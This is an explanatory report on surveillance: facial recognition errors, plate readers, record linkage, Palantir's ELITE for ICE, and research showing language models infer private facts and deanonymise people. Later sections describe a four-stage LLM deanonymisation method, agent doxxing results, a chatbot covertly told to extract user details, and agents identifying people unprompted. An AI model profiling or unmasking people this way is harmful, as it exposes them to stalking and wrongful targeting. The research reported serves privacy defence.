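US agents on the street can also search the government's own photos. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app with access to more than 1.2 billion face images in federal databases. Agents have pulled up these images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. An agent with such an app can identify someone at a demonstration without first putting them on a watchlist.

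### Wrongful arrests

The best-documented wrongful arrests began with retrospective searches. The person matched may be hundreds of miles away, and officers may not meet them until the arrest. After a live alert, a nearby officer can look at the person and ask for identification before deciding what to do.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, as the main suspect in a bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota, and bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that she spent nearly six months in jail, although other accounts give four or five. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports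 that even after the case collapsed, Fargo's mayor said only that "at this time" there was insufficient probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest.

Maryland police obtained a warrant for Kimberlee Williams without telling the court that they suspected her because of a face search. Williams, who had accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma in June 2021, spent six months in jail for a crime she did not commit. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, counts her as the fourteenth known person in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. The true number could be higher, since defendants cannot challenge a search that police conceal.

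Police often try to confirm a match by showing the picture to a witness or comparing the two faces themselves. The ACLU of Maryland explains that this is a poor check because the software has searched a huge collection for somebody who looks like the culprit, so any innocent person it picks probably does look like the culprit. A witness who agrees with the software therefore adds little. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or proof of where the suspect was.

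Officers in several places skipped that work. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in Florida in which officers treated a list of candidates as probable cause. According to Bot Mutiny, British inspectors found the same confusion among investigators, some of whom "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence".

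Alvi Choudhury's case shows how one mistaken arrest can lead to another. After a facial recognition error, British police arrested him for a burglary 100 miles away and took him into custody even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. The national database held his photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action that time but kept the picture. Officers have now taken a second one, and he fears it will produce more false matches.

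### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs the back of each passing car. Software turns the plate into text and stores it with the time, the place and the picture. The system can alert police at once if the plate belongs to a stolen car, but it also keeps scans of cars that nobody is looking for. An officer can later enter a plate and see where and when the car was scanned. If someone drives to a diabetes clinic every month, the scans may reveal their appointments to an officer who has no access to their medical records.

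Plate readers match text, which is more reliable than matching faces, so most objections to them concern searches that work as intended. The largest dispute is about Flock Safety, an American company whose system more than 5,000 police agencies use. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) acknowledges that the cameras are popular with police because they help solve crimes. But an agency can also let other agencies search its scans, so a town that buys cameras to catch local car thieves may end up supplying data to distant officers who do not answer to its council.

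In Pflugerville, Texas, a public records request by a resident, Sam Aly, revealed that outside agencies had searched data from the city's Flock cameras 1.6 million times, as Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*. The city manager had staff cover the lenses before the council voted unanimously in August 2026 to end the contract. The council in Mountain View, California, also voted unanimously to leave Flock, after what Lee (2026), in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, describes as unauthorised access to the city's data. Elsewhere, federal agencies including the Border Patrol searched local scans without the towns' consent, according to *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*, in which the campaign site Stop Flock summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. Many residents worried that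 immigration agents would use the cameras to find their neighbours.

The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of Flock cameras* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged several police officers with misusing Flock data, including one in North Carolina. Access controls do little to stop an officer who has a valid password and searches for personal reasons, so civil liberties lawyers want police to get a warrant before searching stored scans. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the nonprofit law firm Institute for Justice (2026), objects that the readers record ordinary people's movements instead of narrowly targeting criminals.

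Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities dropping Flock surveillance cameras record pace*. The Institute for Justice counts more than 100, but it includes only contracts that ended since the beginning of 2025 and also covers other companies' plate readers. Some councils dropped Flock because of cost as well as data sharing. Others, such as Dunwoody in Georgia, have kept their cameras.

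## Joining records into profiles and risk scores

Scans of one car are easy to join because they all carry the same plate number, but records about people often have no number in common. Marta's records are filed under her email address at the online chemist, a patient number at the clinic and the address of her flat in the property register. Anyone combining these records has to use details such as names and birth dates to work out which ones describe the same woman. Statisticians call this *record linkage*.

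### How software decides that two records match

The most widely used method for joining records is a rule that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a scholarly review. It gives each field, such as postcode or birth date, two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. The second, *u*, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. People move house and clerks mistype dates, so *m* is usually below 1. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence.

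Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. Suppose the chemist's record for Marta agrees with a data broker's record on three fields.

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1 in 30,000 | 28,500 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |

Together the three fields multiply the odds by about 51 million. If the broker's file covers 10 million people and Marta is one of them, the odds that a record picked at random is hers are about 1 in 10 million. Multiplying those odds by 51 million gives about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

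A field that disagrees multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which usually lowers them. If Marta had moved since the broker last updated its file, the postcode would multiply the odds by about 0.1 instead of 900, and the estimated chance of a match would be about 1 in 1,800. Splink's guide suggests that two strangers share a surname about 0.5% of the time. If surnames agree in 95% of true matches, a matching surname would raise Marta's original odds from 5 to 1 to nearly 1,000 to 1.

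The operator then chooses a threshold above which the software links two records, and may ask a person to check the pairs just below it. An operator who accepts links at 84% should expect about one in six of them to join records of two different people.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that two people who match on one field are no more likely to match on another. Relatives can violate this assumption. If Marta had a twin sister living in the same building, their records would agree on postcode, birth date and sex, and the software would report an 84% chance that they belonged to one person. Cousins who share a surname and a village cause a milder version of the problem.

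Britain's Ministry of Justice wrote and uses Splink. Its *Splink Master Record* lists four criminal court, prison and probation databases, which hold about 27 million records before duplicates are removed. Staff use the links between records to find a defendant's probation records before sentencing. In a pilot in Essex, they also use the links to find the police numbers of people on probation, and send those numbers to the police every day to check for new arrests.

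Most of this matching is automatic. The ministry believes that Splink makes fewer errors than earlier methods, but it cannot measure accuracy exactly, because even a human checker can't be sure whether two records match. It offers no complaint procedure for Splink because, it says, the software makes no decisions about people. But a wrong match could still lead a judge to read another person's probation history before sentencing a defendant, and the defendant would have to notice the mistake before anyone could correct it.

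### What a wrong join does to a person

A wrong join puts one person's debts, convictions or illnesses in another person's profile. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, warned that applicants were losing homes and jobs because screening companies had confused them with people of the same name. It issued an opinion that matching records by name alone broke credit reporting law.

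Matching records by birth date as well as name does not always prevent errors. JDP (2025), a background-screening company, describes a lawsuit by a man who lost a job offer on 31 January 2025, three days before he was due to start. His background report listed misdemeanour and felony charges against his twin brother, who has a similar name and the same date of birth. The employer later received a corrected report but did not renew the offer, according to the lawsuit.

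Failing to join two records can also do harm. A hospital that does not connect Marta's old file to her new one may miss a drug allergy. As in face recognition, a stricter threshold makes fewer wrong matches but misses more correct ones.

### What data brokers sell and how a score works

Data brokers join records to sell the result. The Federal Trade Commission examined nine American brokers in *Data Brokers* (2014) and found that they sold marketing lists, tools for checking identities and detecting fraud, and people-search services that return someone's addresses and relatives. One broker had 3,000 categories of data covering nearly every American consumer. The categories on sale included "Diabetes Interest". The commission noted that a maker of sugar-free food could use this category to send discounts, while an insurer could use it to classify someone as higher risk.

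Governments also buy personal data from brokers. In March 2026 the director of the FBI confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys such data on Americans, including location histories, according to *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. The legality of these purchases is disputed.

To produce a risk score, a company puts the joined records in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as late payments or hospital visits. A program uses old rows with known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, to calculate how much weight to give each column when predicting the outcome. Applying the same weights to a new person's row produces that person's score. The company then picks a cut-off beyond which it charges more, refuses an application or starts an investigation.

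A score built from perfectly joined records can still harm people if its designers choose the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It did not use race. The study compared the scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large teaching hospital.

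At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study counted people who missed an offer of care but did not track their health afterwards. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict a combination of cost and health, the measured bias fell by 84%.

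Language models widen the range of records that can go into a profile. Older scoring programs need facts in columns, but much of what an organisation knows is in caseworkers' notes, complaint emails and scanned letters. A model can read these and fill in the columns, sometimes by inferring details the writer never stated. It can also turn an ordinary question into a search across several files. An official could ask for everyone in a district whose visa has expired and who visited a clinic this year, without going through a database specialist who might object. The model may also misread a note or invent a detail, and the error then looks like any other entry in the table.

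### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir, an American company, sells software for combining and searching an organisation's databases. It has worked for the immigration agency ICE since at least 2014. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump’s Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025) lists a $41 million contract from that year for a case management system, and a five-year renewal in 2022 for about $90 million. In April 2025, Palantir received a contract of almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026) reports that ICE has since cancelled a competition for its visa-screening system and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry platform, without naming a price.

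The main dispute concerns ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described the tool, based on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. The score draws on data from the US health department and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

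The score concerns where somebody lives, not whether the law allows their deportation. If officers acted on addresses that were 84% likely to be right, about one visit in six would be to the wrong home. The real error rate is unknown. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) find no public information on ELITE's accuracy, its exact data sources or the human checks on its results.

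Palantir (2026) defended its work in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The company denies building a master database for the government and says it keeps each customer's system separate. It describes ELITE as a way to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It adds that the joined data helps officers see when a court order or a person's legal status prevents removal. This is a fair point, since an officer with an incomplete file is more likely to detain the wrong person. Palantir also says its software keeps a permanent log of every action, so investigators can trace misuse.

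EFF replies that it never accused Palantir of building a single database. It objects to ICE agents being able to search many databases through one screen, which may amount to the same thing for an agent. EFF also disputes that ELITE is only for finding specific people. According to sworn testimony in Oregon, ICE also used the tool to choose where to carry out sweeps. The user guide includes instructions for switching off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset.

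The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE as a tool that produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. On that basis, the department does not class it as "high impact", a label that would bring stricter risk controls. The testimony and the guide are better evidence of how agents use ELITE than the descriptions from Palantir and the department, which mostly explain what the tool is for. But no public figures show how many raids or arrests began with it.

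Court filings show that health officials gave ICE data it was not allowed to have from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria had allowed officials to share some details, including home addresses, but only for immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. On 7 January 2026, officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. ICE passed the file to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

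ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July, the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent it again, and a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official said he knew of no more copies but could not promise that the agency had found every version. Palantir told NPR it had purged the data. When the states asked how the government had made sure of this, it answered that staff had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and then deleted it there. Palantir's log covers actions on its own platform, so it would be little help in tracing a file shared through Teams.

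Chhabria had paused the sharing in May. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he later told the states and the government to agree on what his order should cover. Nothing in the public record establishes that anyone loaded the January file into ELITE.

ICE is also adding data from other sources. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) cites procurement records showing that ICE plans to buy more data from LexisNexis, a large data broker, for use in a Palantir platform. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reports that ICE gave Palantir voter data and that Palantir was preparing to enter it into a surveillance tool. The documents show that ICE shared the data, but not that it was later used in an arrest.

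*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the ELITE app is standard on deportation officers' phones. One officer hired during the agency's recent expansion said recruits could use it before they had full background clearance. Loftus also reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for such a tool.

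### British intelligence agencies

Britain's intelligence agencies have joined records in bulk for decades. Between 1998 and 2005, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5 began secretly collecting "bulk personal datasets", which held millions of records on phone calls, travel, internet use and financial transactions. In 2016 a tribunal ruled that supervision of access to the datasets had been inadequate for 17 years and had breached the right to privacy (The Intercept, 2016). A Privacy International lawyer quoted in an earlier article said the agencies accept that most people in the datasets are not suspected of anything (The Intercept, 2016).

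The agencies argue that they need large files to find a few dangerous people. David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed these powers for the government in 2016, concluded that the operational case for bulk personal datasets was proven. An investigator with only a nickname and a travel date, for example, may be able to identify a suspect by comparing several files.

AI's contribution is harder to establish. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* collected the public evidence. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. The UK government has promised a further £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. UK intelligence agencies have also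 asked the government to relax the safeguards on bulk datasets so that they can train AI models on them, according to Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws*.

Privacy International also believes that the agencies probably use AI to analyse people's moods, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. It has no direct evidence from inside the agencies, which are exempt from freedom of information requests. *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* explains that the group inferred some uses from what police forces do and others from practice abroad. The inference is reasonable, since the tools exist and the agencies have the data, but it cannot show how often the agencies do these things or to how many people.

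The group worries most that agencies will go from using data mostly to investigate known threats to using it to predict unknown ones. As with face recognition, searching a whole population for a few plotters could flag mostly innocent people even at a low error rate. An agency might accept these errors if a flag led only to a closer look at someone's file, but a flag would be a poor reason to search their home.

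Marion Oswald, who co-wrote a study of British attitudes to automated data analysis, told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody looks at it. Some people see less harm when the analysis is automated, because no human reads most of the data.

### Monitoring employees

Employers can build detailed profiles because they already hold much of the data, from door passes and work computers to sick notes. In December 2023, for example, the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, fined Amazon's French warehouse business after examining the handheld scanners that workers use to process parcels. The software recorded when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon treated as a sign of careless work. It also recorded when a scanner was idle for more than ten minutes, and logged shorter pauses separately. Amazon kept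 each worker's figures for 31 days. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every short break, while Amazon argued that such systems are standard in the industry and necessary for safety and quality.

Business Insider reported in April 2020 that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, used a map that rated its stores by how likely they were to unionise. The ratings applied to stores, not individual workers, and combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office.

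Software can now also analyse what employees write. CNBC reported in February 2024 that companies including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks used software from Aware, a firm that applies AI to messages in workplace chat programs. Aware said it held data from more than three million employees. It also said that its analytics tool reported the mood of groups without naming anyone, but that a separate tool for investigations could identify individuals.

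Employers usually justify monitoring as a way to improve performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples totaling about 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it did find a small increase in stress. Most of that research predates language models, so it can't show whether newer tools do better.

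Many workers suspect that employers already use AI to read their messages and score them for dismissal or promotion. This is technically possible, and a few vendors advertise predictions of who is about to resign, but there is no reliable count of how many employers act on such scores. An employee who misses a promotion rarely learns whether a score affected the decision.

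## Inferring private facts and identifying anonymous people

Record linkage needs tables, in which a program can compare one postcode with another, but Marta's posts on the diabetes forum are plain text. To learn her age or name from them, someone used to have to read them all and work out what they implied, and few people would do that to find out about a stranger. A language model can now do the reading and much of the reasoning for a few dollars. Researchers call deducing personal facts such as her age *attribute inference*. Attaching a real identity to a pseudonymous account, or to a record without a name, is *re-identification* or deanonymisation.

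### How small clues reveal a place, an age or a job

Suppose Marta writes on the forum: "Tram 6 is stopping short of the river again, so I walked the rest and reached the office with my sugar at 3.8. All the VAT returns are due on Friday. The roadworks people are using my old primary school, which shut the year I turned nine, as a depot."

The post contains no name, town, age or job title. But transport operators publish closure notices, and probably only one city had a tram 6 that stopped short of a river that week. A blood sugar of 3.8 is in the units that Britain and many other countries use, while an American meter would show about 68. Someone with several VAT returns to file probably works in accounts. Local records show when the school closed, which gives Marta's age to within a year. Perhaps only a handful of people fit all of these clues, though thousands fit each one.

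*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a similar post. Its writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout and the price of karak, a spiced tea, and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details suggest the writer is in Doha, Qatar, and aged about 28 to 33.

### How often the guesses are right

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, were the first to test this thoroughly. They recorded by hand what the comments in 520 Reddit profiles revealed about eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the researchers' answer on its first guess 85% of the time and within three guesses 95% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn".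 GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane.

The 85% figure covers only the attributes the researchers felt fairly certain about themselves, 1,066 in all, or about two of the eight per person. It doesn't mean GPT-4 could work out 85% of the facts about any Reddit user. The answers used to score GPT-4 were the researchers' own careful judgments, which the account holders never confirmed. So the test showed that GPT-4 could nearly match a person who had a search engine and could see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4 was about 240 times faster and cost about a hundredth as much. These savings in time and money matter more than the accuracy because they let one person profile thousands of others.

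Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, checked their program's guesses against better answers, the age or sex that 208 Reddit users had given in a tag on their own accounts. They removed comments that stated the answer outright, and the program was right 85% of the time. A model given all of a person's comments at once, as Staab and colleagues had done, was right 92% of the time, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

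GraphProfiler's advantage is that it records which posts led to each guess. Those posts were typically only about 3% of a person's history, but deleting them reduced the program's success much more than deleting the same number of random posts. Marta could therefore hide a lot about herself by deleting a few posts, if she knew which ones.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that gather a pseudonymous user's activity on Reddit or Twitter and write a profile from it, so an attacker doesn't have to collect the posts.

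### What chats with an AI reveal

Companies and researchers share chat logs on the assumption that removing names and other identifying details makes them safe. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this assumption with complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which they detected users describing themselves, then asked a language model to guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

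The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender. The high score for country may partly reflect language, since a history in Portuguese almost certainly came from Brazil.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were male and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It misidentified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit the stereotypes lose privacy, and others may end up with a false profile. A newer model might make fewer of these errors, which would help people who don't fit the stereotypes but harm those who do.

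A single conversation can reveal a lot about a person. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats between a chatbot and a simulated user, whose background came from a US health survey. The simulated users were told to keep personal details private, but another model could still recover between 33% and 41% of the 21 facts in each user's profile. Its first guess at a fact was right 76.5% of the time. Because the chats were about mental health, all but one exposed something sensitive about the user's mental health. Exposure also occurred in shorter chats and among less distressed users. Real people may be more or less careful than simulated ones.

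An assistant can also reveal private facts about its user when it writes to someone else. Suppose Marta's assistant confirms her hotel for a work conference. It remembers that she has diabetes, so it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the colleague who arranges the trip can guess. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) tested five recent models on 950 cases of this kind, in which the task did not require the assistant to reveal the user's health, religion or money problems.

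When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but a second model acting as the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25%. These rates are somewhat higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers generated five replies per case, allowed three guesses at each, and counted a leak if any guess was right. A more discreet assistant could just ask whether the room has a fridge.

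A chatbot's operator can also deliberately collect clues about users. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to learn the user's home, age and sex. The simulated users were told not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot still got 59% of the facts right.

### Working out where a photograph was taken

Language models that accept images can infer where a photograph was taken from its shop signs, road markings, plants and rooftops, just as they can use clues in text. Deleting the photograph's location tag does not remove these clues.

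Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested how well 25 of these models could work out where a picture was taken. The models did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media, perhaps because people tend to photograph distinctive places, while a random stretch of road may have nothing to identify it. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model was far better than non-experts at working out the locations of 50 private selfies from the internet.

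Standard tests of how well AI can work out where a photo was taken have made general-purpose models look weaker than they are, compared with specialised programs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% to 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that the specialised programs learned from or searched. A program could therefore do well by recognising the photographer instead of the place. When the researchers kept each photographer's pictures in either the test or that data, but not both, three specialised methods became 27% to 39% less accurate at naming the country, and two general-purpose models rose to first and second place. A stalker with a picture of someone's balcony may therefore need only an ordinary chatbot to work out where it is.

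### Re-identification before language models

Even before language models, removing names was not enough to make records anonymous. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, birth date and sex together could single out 87% of Americans.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Suppose 10,000 people live in Marta's postcode area, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,000 possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 × 80 × 2), far more than the number of residents, so there is about an 84% chance that nobody else in the area shares Marta's. Anyone with a list of names, postcodes, birth dates and sexes, such as an electoral roll, could then identify an unnamed medical record as hers.

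A person's tastes can also identify them. For a competition, Netflix published a large set of film ratings with the names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a few films per person.

Both methods needed structured data. The medical record and the electoral roll share three fields, and Netflix and IMDb ratings both have a title, a score and a date. A program could compare the fields and give more weight to a match on an obscure film than on a hit. Marta's post and her LinkedIn page share no such fields. "VAT returns due on Friday" and "bookkeeper" have no words in common, so somebody had to read both and see the connection. This took so much effort that investigators did it only for important targets, which protected nearly everyone else.

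Language models have also made the older attacks easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents on groups of 1,000 users. When the agents had only two of a person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time. The original method was right 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% with looser date matching. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method. With eight ratings, both agents and the original method were right at least 97% of the time.

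The team also tested an agent with web access on 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent identified 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed their identities from public evidence. The team had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to AOL users in general.

Agents may identify people even when nobody asks them to. When Ko and colleagues gave agents an ordinary analysis task, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right named person in 16 of 20 cases. Instructions to protect privacy reduced these identifications but made the agents worse at the task.

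### Matching accounts in four stages

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed how language models can identify people from text alone. Their method has four stages:

- **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
- **Search.** Software turns the summary into an embedding and finds the profiles with the most similar embeddings among thousands of candidates.
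- **Reason.** A more capable model compares the closest candidates with the target, looking for details that agree or conflict.
- **Calibrate.** The system rates how sure it is and gives a name only if the rating is above a threshold.

For Marta, the search might return a hundred bookkeepers in cities with trams. The reasoning stage could discard those who are too young or grew up elsewhere.

The researchers first tried a simpler method, in which an AI agent received a summary of an account and searched the web for its owner. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because their accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages, and they removed the links, names and usernames before the test. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision was 90% (226 of 251) and its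 recall was 67% (226 of 338). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A larger test used the four-stage method to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the four-stage method found 45.1% of the right accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. Searching by embedding alone found only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from reasoning.

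The number of candidates mattered less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The amount of overlap between a person's two sets of posts mattered more. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at the same precision was 3% for people with one film in common between the two sets and 48% for those with ten or more.

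### Why truly anonymous people are harder to identify

The Hacker News users were easy to identify because they had not been trying to hide. People who put a LinkedIn link on their profile have little reason to be vague about their employer or university, and the researchers left such details in. Someone who uses a pseudonym to discuss an illness may omit or change those details. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker could identify. To avoid relying on people who had linked their accounts, they also split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. However, two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts.

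The tests also differ from practice because every target in the main tests had a match among the candidates. In a real attack, most of a forum's users will not be on the attacker's list of LinkedIn profiles, so precision falls, as it does for police cameras in a large crowd.

Let *π* be the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, let *T* be the share the system names correctly and *M* the share it names wrongly. Let *F* be the share of targets without a match whom it names anyway. Then precision is *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*). Suppose a system correctly names 45% of targets who have a match, and wrongly names 0.5% of targets, whether or not they have a match.

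| Share of targets who have a match | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of those who did, with 90% precision. That estimate is shaky because the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish the low error rate it requires. In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so 90% precision allows only one false match among the other 999,900.

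Results from real interviews are more modest. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It gave 11 names, and nine appeared to be right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, attacked all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 identities, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because there is no list of right answers and so some correct guesses may be impossible to confirm. But most of the interviewees seem to have been safe from these attacks. Scientists were at greater risk because their papers are public.

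### The AgentDoxx test

Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews as a test with known answers. Each describes the working life of a real person who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own name. A language model wrote the interviews from public web pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human readers could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones.

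The researchers tested 15 set-ups of different models, most with web search, and blocked the original Reddit discussions from the search results. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of the five used *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

The hard part was finding the right web page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the systems identified them 91% of the time. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. Blocking search engines or taking down pages would not prevent this.

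Wrong answers can harm people too. When the right name was in the search results but the system chose a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time. An attacker can avoid many of these errors by accepting only answers that the system rates as highly confident. For the six strongest systems with search, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

AgentDoxx does not measure the risk to an average person, because everyone in it had sought some publicity and had a web page that matched their interview. Marta, who has a forum account and a short LinkedIn page, would be harder to find than they were, but a local politician or a scientist with unusual research interests might be just as easy.

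### Why removing names and asking for privacy are not enough

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs, or hand them to litigants, usually remove names first. Staab and colleagues ran a Microsoft masking tool on their set of Reddit comments. GPT-4 still worked out the right location 55% of the time, down from 86% before masking. The tool was most useful when people had stated a fact directly. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 69% to 62% on the clues that human readers had found hardest.

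Wen and Li found the same weakness in re-identification. They used Presidio, the Microsoft tool that the CommonPool auditors used, to mask names in 143 of their interviews that at least one system had identified. This changed only 0.42% of the characters. The 12 systems tested identified an average of 75.1% of the interviews before masking and 62.0% afterwards. At least one system still identified 85.3% of the masked interviews.

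Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones protected anonymity better than removing them. Average accuracy fell to 34.2%, and no system could identify 44 of the 143 people. But some models detected conflicts between the details, treated the false ones as transcription errors and still named the right person. A published interview full of invented facts may also be useless to researchers.

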